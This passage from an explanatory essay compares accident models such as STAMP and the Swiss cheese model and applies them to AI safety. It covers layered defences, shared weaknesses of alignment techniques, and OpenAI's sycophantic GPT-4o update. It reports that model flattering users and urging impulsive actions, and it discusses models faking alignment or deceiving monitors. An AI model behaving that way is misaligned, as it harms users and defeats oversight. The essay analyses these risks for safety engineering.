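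A controller enforces a constraint by sending commands and receiving feedback. For the doors, the controller might be a computer that commands the motors and receives readings of the train's speed and position. The computer also needs a process model, which is its information about the current state of the train. If the process model wrongly shows that the train has stopped, the computer may run its program correctly and still open the doors while the train is moving at full speed. People have process models too, and a driver who mistakes one platform for another may open the doors on the wrong side.

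STAMP extends this to several levels of control. The driver supervises the computer, managers supervise the driver, and a regulator supervises the company. Each level constrains the one below through rules, designs or budgets, and relies on reports and inspections for feedback. If drivers stop reporting a door fault because nobody repairs it, managers may conclude that the doors are fine and cut maintenance further. This feedback loop can make the railway more dangerous over several years without any single event marking the change.

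Engineers can apply the same ideas before an accident with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system's controllers, control actions and feedback, and check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for conditions that could produce each unsafe action, such as a wrong process model or missing feedback.

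For the lander's engines, the four ways look like this:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it when safety requires it | The software never shuts down the engines after touchdown, and the lander tips over |
| The controller provides it when it creates a hazard | The software shuts down the engines while the lander is still in the air |
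| The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shutdown comes more than 50 thousandths of a second after touchdown, and the lander may tip over |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | The engines stop braking before the lander has slowed enough |

The probable accident fits the second row, though an analyst could also describe it as a shutdown that came too early. The categories overlap, which matters little as long as the analyst finds the danger.

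The table also shows why the designers couldn't just make shutdown harder. The engines had to keep running until touchdown and then stop almost immediately. To meet both constraints, the software needed an accurate process model. The software's touchdown record was wrong for about a minute before the lander reached 40 metres, and the later, correct sensor readings did not clear it.

A STAMP analysis would then move up to the people who controlled the design. Test engineers had seen the false signals in 1997, but the software team did not get this information in a useful form. JPL had only about ten technical and management people overseeing the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Communication between JPL and NASA headquarters was also poor. According to NASA, headquarters set objectives that JPL took to be fixed limits on cost and schedule. JPL responded by promoting the project instead of presenting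 a rigorous risk assessment, and headquarters took this as agreement, so each had a wrong process model of the other's position.

To save money, managers had also approved leaving out the equipment for sending data during the descent. This left the designers of later landers without that feedback, though it did not cause the crash.

It is less clear that STPA would have saved the mission, because an older method had already found the danger. Before the landing, a team of JPL experts used a fault tree, which starts with a loss and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. JPL reports that this analysis identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. But Lockheed Martin's description of the software design and testing reassured the team, and the project did not adequately check whether the software dealt with such a signal.

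### Does STAMP work better?

STPA lists unsafe control actions and the conditions that could cause them, but it doesn't give their probabilities. This is a serious drawback for a manager who can fix only some of the problems, or for a regulator who has set a numerical limit on risk. Leveson replies that design errors are not random events. The lander's software would have made the same mistake every time it received a long enough false signal, so a failure rate based on worn parts would have been meaningless. This is a good answer for software errors, but it is less convincing for valves and batteries, whose failure rates engineers can measure, and it doesn't help the manager decide what to fix first.

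The method can also take a lot of work, since a large system has many controllers and each may issue many commands. Leveson reports that in her experience it is more effective, less expensive and easier to use than current techniques, but independent comparisons would be more persuasive because she invented it. A full analysis would probably be a waste of time for a single lathe with a missing guard. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems as almost totally different fields.

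In *Systems Thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and Accident Analysis* (2014), Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson analysed a train derailment at Grayrigg in England with STAMP, with an Australian method based on Swiss cheese, and with AcciMap, Rasmussen's diagram of causes at different levels of an organisation. They found that all three methods applied systems thinking. STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly, but the other two presented their findings more concisely. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a viable choice.

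Their study is some evidence against Leveson's view that the Swiss cheese model is obsolete. But it covers one accident that investigators had already explained, so it cannot show which method would have found the danger beforehand.

That is difficult to test for any accident model. Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could refute Swiss cheese. STAMP has a similar problem, because after almost any accident an analyst can name a constraint that somebody should have enforced. A fairer test would be to have separate teams analyze the same new design with different methods, then compare the hazards they list with those that appear in service. But major accidents are so rare that it could take decades to learn which team had found the hazards that mattered.

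## How Hendrycks's teaching material argues against chains of events in AI safety

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, covers accident models in both his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and his online course on machine learning safety. The textbook presents the Swiss cheese model, fault trees, and the bow tie model, a diagram with measures to prevent an accident on one side and measures to limit the damage on the other. Hendrycks accepts that these models can help find hazards in some systems, but he reports that safety engineers largely consider them "overly simplistic and outdated", and he then turns to systemic models such as STAMP. The course also moves from the older models to systemic ones, and a participant writes in *Summary of ML Safety Course* that the older models "implicitly assume linear causality".

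The domino model is one of the chain-of-events models that Hendrycks argues against, although he does not name Heinrich in this discussion. Neither the textbook's index nor the outline of the course's lecture on accident models lists Heinrich or dominoes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on Leveson's book, present event chains alongside later variants of the domino model. In one variant, which Bird and Loftus published in 1976, the first domino is a lack of control by management, which Heinrich never added to his model.

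Hendrycks describes chain-of-events reasoning as a neat line that leads back to a root cause. This description fits Heinrich's model better than the models Hendrycks names. Reason's model has no single root cause, and in the textbook's own fault tree, a fire requires a combination of fuel, oxygen and heat. Hendrycks's other name for the family, "component failure accident models", is fairer, because all of them are used mainly to find something that failed.

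### Three reasons against component failure models

Hendrycks first argues that accidents can happen without any component failing. His main example is the Mars Polar Lander, in which he thinks every component did what its designers intended. This slightly overstates the case, since the software specification had left out a system requirement. In a more everyday example, he says a diligent operator may become less careful if they come to believe that a machine has taken over part of the job. The machine works as designed, but the operator may miss something they would once have caught.

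The second reason is nonlinear causality. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks advertisements by relevance and learns from clicks. People click more on whatever is at the top, so the system has to correct for position. Suppose that advertisement A attracts clicks from 5 percent of viewers in first place and 2 percent in second. Advertisement B is slightly better, at 6 and 2.4 percent, but A starts at the top. These invented numbers can go wrong in two ways:

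- If the system ignores position, it compares 5 percent for A with 2.4 percent for B. A stays at the top indefinitely.
- If the system assumes that first place multiplies clicks by four, it cuts A's score to 1.25 and moves B up. In the next round it cuts B's score to 1.5, below A's 2, and moves A back. The two keep swapping places.

With the true factor of 2.5, B moves to the top and stays there.

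No single click causes either problem, and preventing one click would change nothing. An analyst could still describe the loop as a chain, in which Monday's ranking produces Monday's clicks and those produce Tuesday's ranking. A single change, a better estimate of the effect of position, would even fix it. But that change is to the rule the system applies every day, and an investigator who studied only one day's events could easily miss it.

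The third reason is indirect causality. In Hendrycks's example, guests at a crowded venue keep spilling their drinks. The organiser could ask the people who spilled drinks last time to be more careful, but Hendrycks expects this to achieve little. A bigger room or a shorter guest list would work better, because crowding makes spills likely no matter who attends. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, adds that if people prevent one path to an accident, another may be likely to happen instead.

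This is probably the most useful of the three reasons for deciding what to fix. It is weaker as an argument against describing accidents as chains of events, because each spill can still have an ordinary chain in which a guest steps back, bumps an elbow and tips a glass. Crowding makes many such chains more likely. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, suggesting that using fewer of them might reduce risk more than adding safeguards against losing control of one.

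He also contrasts the assumptions of older models with those of STAMP. Heinrich fits the older column only in part:

| Older assumption | STAMP's assumption | Heinrich's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of directly related events cause accidents | Accidents are complex processes that involve the whole sociotechnical system | He held the older view, with five factors in a fixed order |
| More reliable components make a system safer | High reliability is not enough for safety | He was closer to the older view and wanted better guards and safer conduct |
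| Operator error causes most accidents | Operator error is a product of the environment | He attributed 88 percent to unsafe acts but listed poor supervision as an underlying cause |
| People must assign blame to learn from accidents | People must understand how the whole system contributed | He charged each accident to one cause but gave employers the main duty of prevention |
| Major accidents happen when random events coincide | Systems tend to move toward higher risk | He held neither view and expected many similar minor accidents for each major one |

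### When layers share a weakness

Hendrycks criticises the Swiss cheese model but still recommends building AI safety in layers. He thinks it is often reasonable to assume that each new layer removes about 90 percent of the remaining risk. One of his examples has three layers: training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from harmful actions, and using other AI systems to watch for misbehaviour.

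This is consistent, because layers can be good engineering even if the Swiss cheese model is a poor general theory of accidents. But the calculation of their combined effect is easy to misuse. Suppose 10,000 hazards reach three layers, and each layer on its own stops 90 percent of them. If the layers fail independently, 1,000 hazards get past the first, 100 get past the second, and 10, or 0.1 percent, get past the third.

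Suppose 200 of the 10,000 hazards exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Each layer on its own still lets 1,000 through, those 200 plus 800 of the other 9,800. If the layers fail independently on the other 9,800, only about 5 of them get past all three. With the 200, the total is about 205, or 2 percent, which is about twenty times as many as before.

Engineers who tested the layers one at a time would find in both cases that each stopped 90 percent of hazards. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, since at least 200 hazards would still get through. A fourth layer that lacked this weakness and stopped 90 percent of the hazards reaching it would cut the total to about 20.

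Hendrycks writes of removing 90 percent of the risks "still present", and if every layer does that, the result is 0.1 percent. But engineers can only check this by testing each layer on the hazards that the others missed. Hendrycks warns that extra layers add complexity and may interact badly. He also points out that another set of defences work in largely different areas, which should help. But he doesn't warn about common-cause failure when he gives the 90 percent figure, where readers most need the warning.

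Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm, would fail together. If ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They share five weaknesses:

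- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way.

A company that combined these three techniques would therefore get less protection than one would expect from the number of layers. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts. They judge that only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, clearly causes both to fail.

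Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They recorded whether a condition could plausibly defeat a technique but didn't estimate how often it would. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that the layers are independent, but it can't show whether the shared part is 2 percent of hazards or far less.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

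A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained and released the update. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

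Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

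OpenAI did not analyse the incident with any of the accident models discussed here, so the three readings below are not the company's own.

In Heinrich's model, the accident is a sycophantic answer, and the injury is whatever harm follows, for example if a user acts on an impulse that the chatbot encouraged. The third domino could be either an unsafe act (the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts) or a hazard (the new reward signal). Heinrich's rule would make the analyst choose one. If the analyst chose the act, the second domino might be overconfidence in favourable numbers, and the company would tell its managers to listen to testers. If the analyst chose the hazard, engineers would remove the signal. Cancelling the launch would have prevented this incident, but removing the signal might not have, since OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused it.

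In the Swiss cheese model, the defences were the automated evaluations, the expert testers, the safety evaluations and the trial with users. The automated evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. The expert testers had doubts, but these alone could not stop the launch. An analyst using this model would recommend that OpenAI add a test for sycophancy and let testers' concerns block a release.

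The new reward signal and the trial also shared a weakness. Both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the trial also used users' preferences and usage patterns. If people approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it. The more flattering model then does well in a trial that measures their approval, so a larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

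In a STAMP analysis, the safety constraint is that GPT-4o must not please users at the expense of their interests. OpenAI's published principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so the analyst would ask why the controls did not enforce this. Part of the answer is that managers had a wrong process model, in which users' approval was evidence that GPT-4o was good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

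The process model was also out of date. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus for the company. Flattery does little damage when someone asks about a poem but is dangerous when they ask whether to leave a marriage, so the hazard could grow even if ChatGPT itself stayed the same. A STAMP analyst would have OpenAI measure the effects of its answers over longer periods, regularly review what people use the product for, and decide who has the authority to stop a launch.

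That feedback would also need to be specific, because an average over all conversations could easily hide exceptions. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, a rival company, on its own model, Claude. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

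STAMP gives the fullest analysis here, mainly because it includes the loop between users' approval and training. But OpenAI found much of this without using STAMP. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The simplest model was also useful in the emergency, because once the update was out, removing one link, the new version, was the right way to stop the harm. However, that would not have prevented the next bad update.

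### Systemic models and highly capable AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, goes further than Hendrycks. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical fixes and confusing safety with the reliability of models. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology, so an AI model can't be safe in isolation.

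Dobbe uses two examples to distinguish reliability from safety. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and help a malicious user persecute a group of people. An AI weather forecast may be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that people should often use simpler systems where safety is critical. The examples are good evidence for the distinction, but they don't show that a general-purpose model can never be part of a safe system. His weather example suggests how even an unreliable model could be part of one.

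Researchers have started to apply STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried it on a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. At the time, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but did not describe a systematic way of finding hazards.

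Whether STPA would do better in practice is still uncertain. Mylius recommends a pilot study in which a company would compare the hazards STPA finds with those it already knows about, and track the cost. In response to the complaint that STPA takes too much work, he cites two Google engineers who spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That result is encouraging, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerned ordinary software.

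*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data can go. Language model agents often add each tool's output to the text they work from, so one output can influence everything they do afterwards. For example, an agent might read a confidential note with one tool and then email it with another. Engineers can use STPA to identify this hazard and then block the transfer with a rule outside the model, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

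*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool that carries out STPA, then applies STPA to that kind of tool. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed with unresolved errors. The tool's controls include a voting procedure, but if the votes come from copies of one model, the copies may share blind spots, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

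Some alignment researchers accept that systems thinking suits companies and regulators but doubt that it helps much with alignment itself. STAMP requires analysts to identify levels of control, as they can for a railway. A neural network also has levels of a kind, but researchers don't understand them well enough to assign each one a constraint and enforce it. Unlike a train door, a highly capable AI with aims of its own might also deceive the people who monitor it, so that the feedback looks reassuring just when they are losing control.

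One reply is that an analyst doesn't need to see inside a model to find hazards in how people use it. Mylius makes this point about the filters, monitors and emergency procedures around a model, which can interact in dangerous ways whatever happens inside it. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* defends the systems view partly by pointing to its usefulness in information security and defence, where people also face powerful adversaries. An analyst can even treat alignment as a safety constraint, which requires the AI to try to do what its operator wants, and ask who enforces that constraint and on what evidence.

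This is a good reply for AI systems that people can still monitor and shut down, but it doesn't solve the hardest technical problem. STPA might show that a company has no trustworthy evidence about whether its model is deceiving it, but it can't show the company how to get that evidence. If a model became capable enough to defeat every control around it, safety would depend mainly on what the model was trying to do. Dobbe's argument that safety can't be designed into the model alone would then help little.
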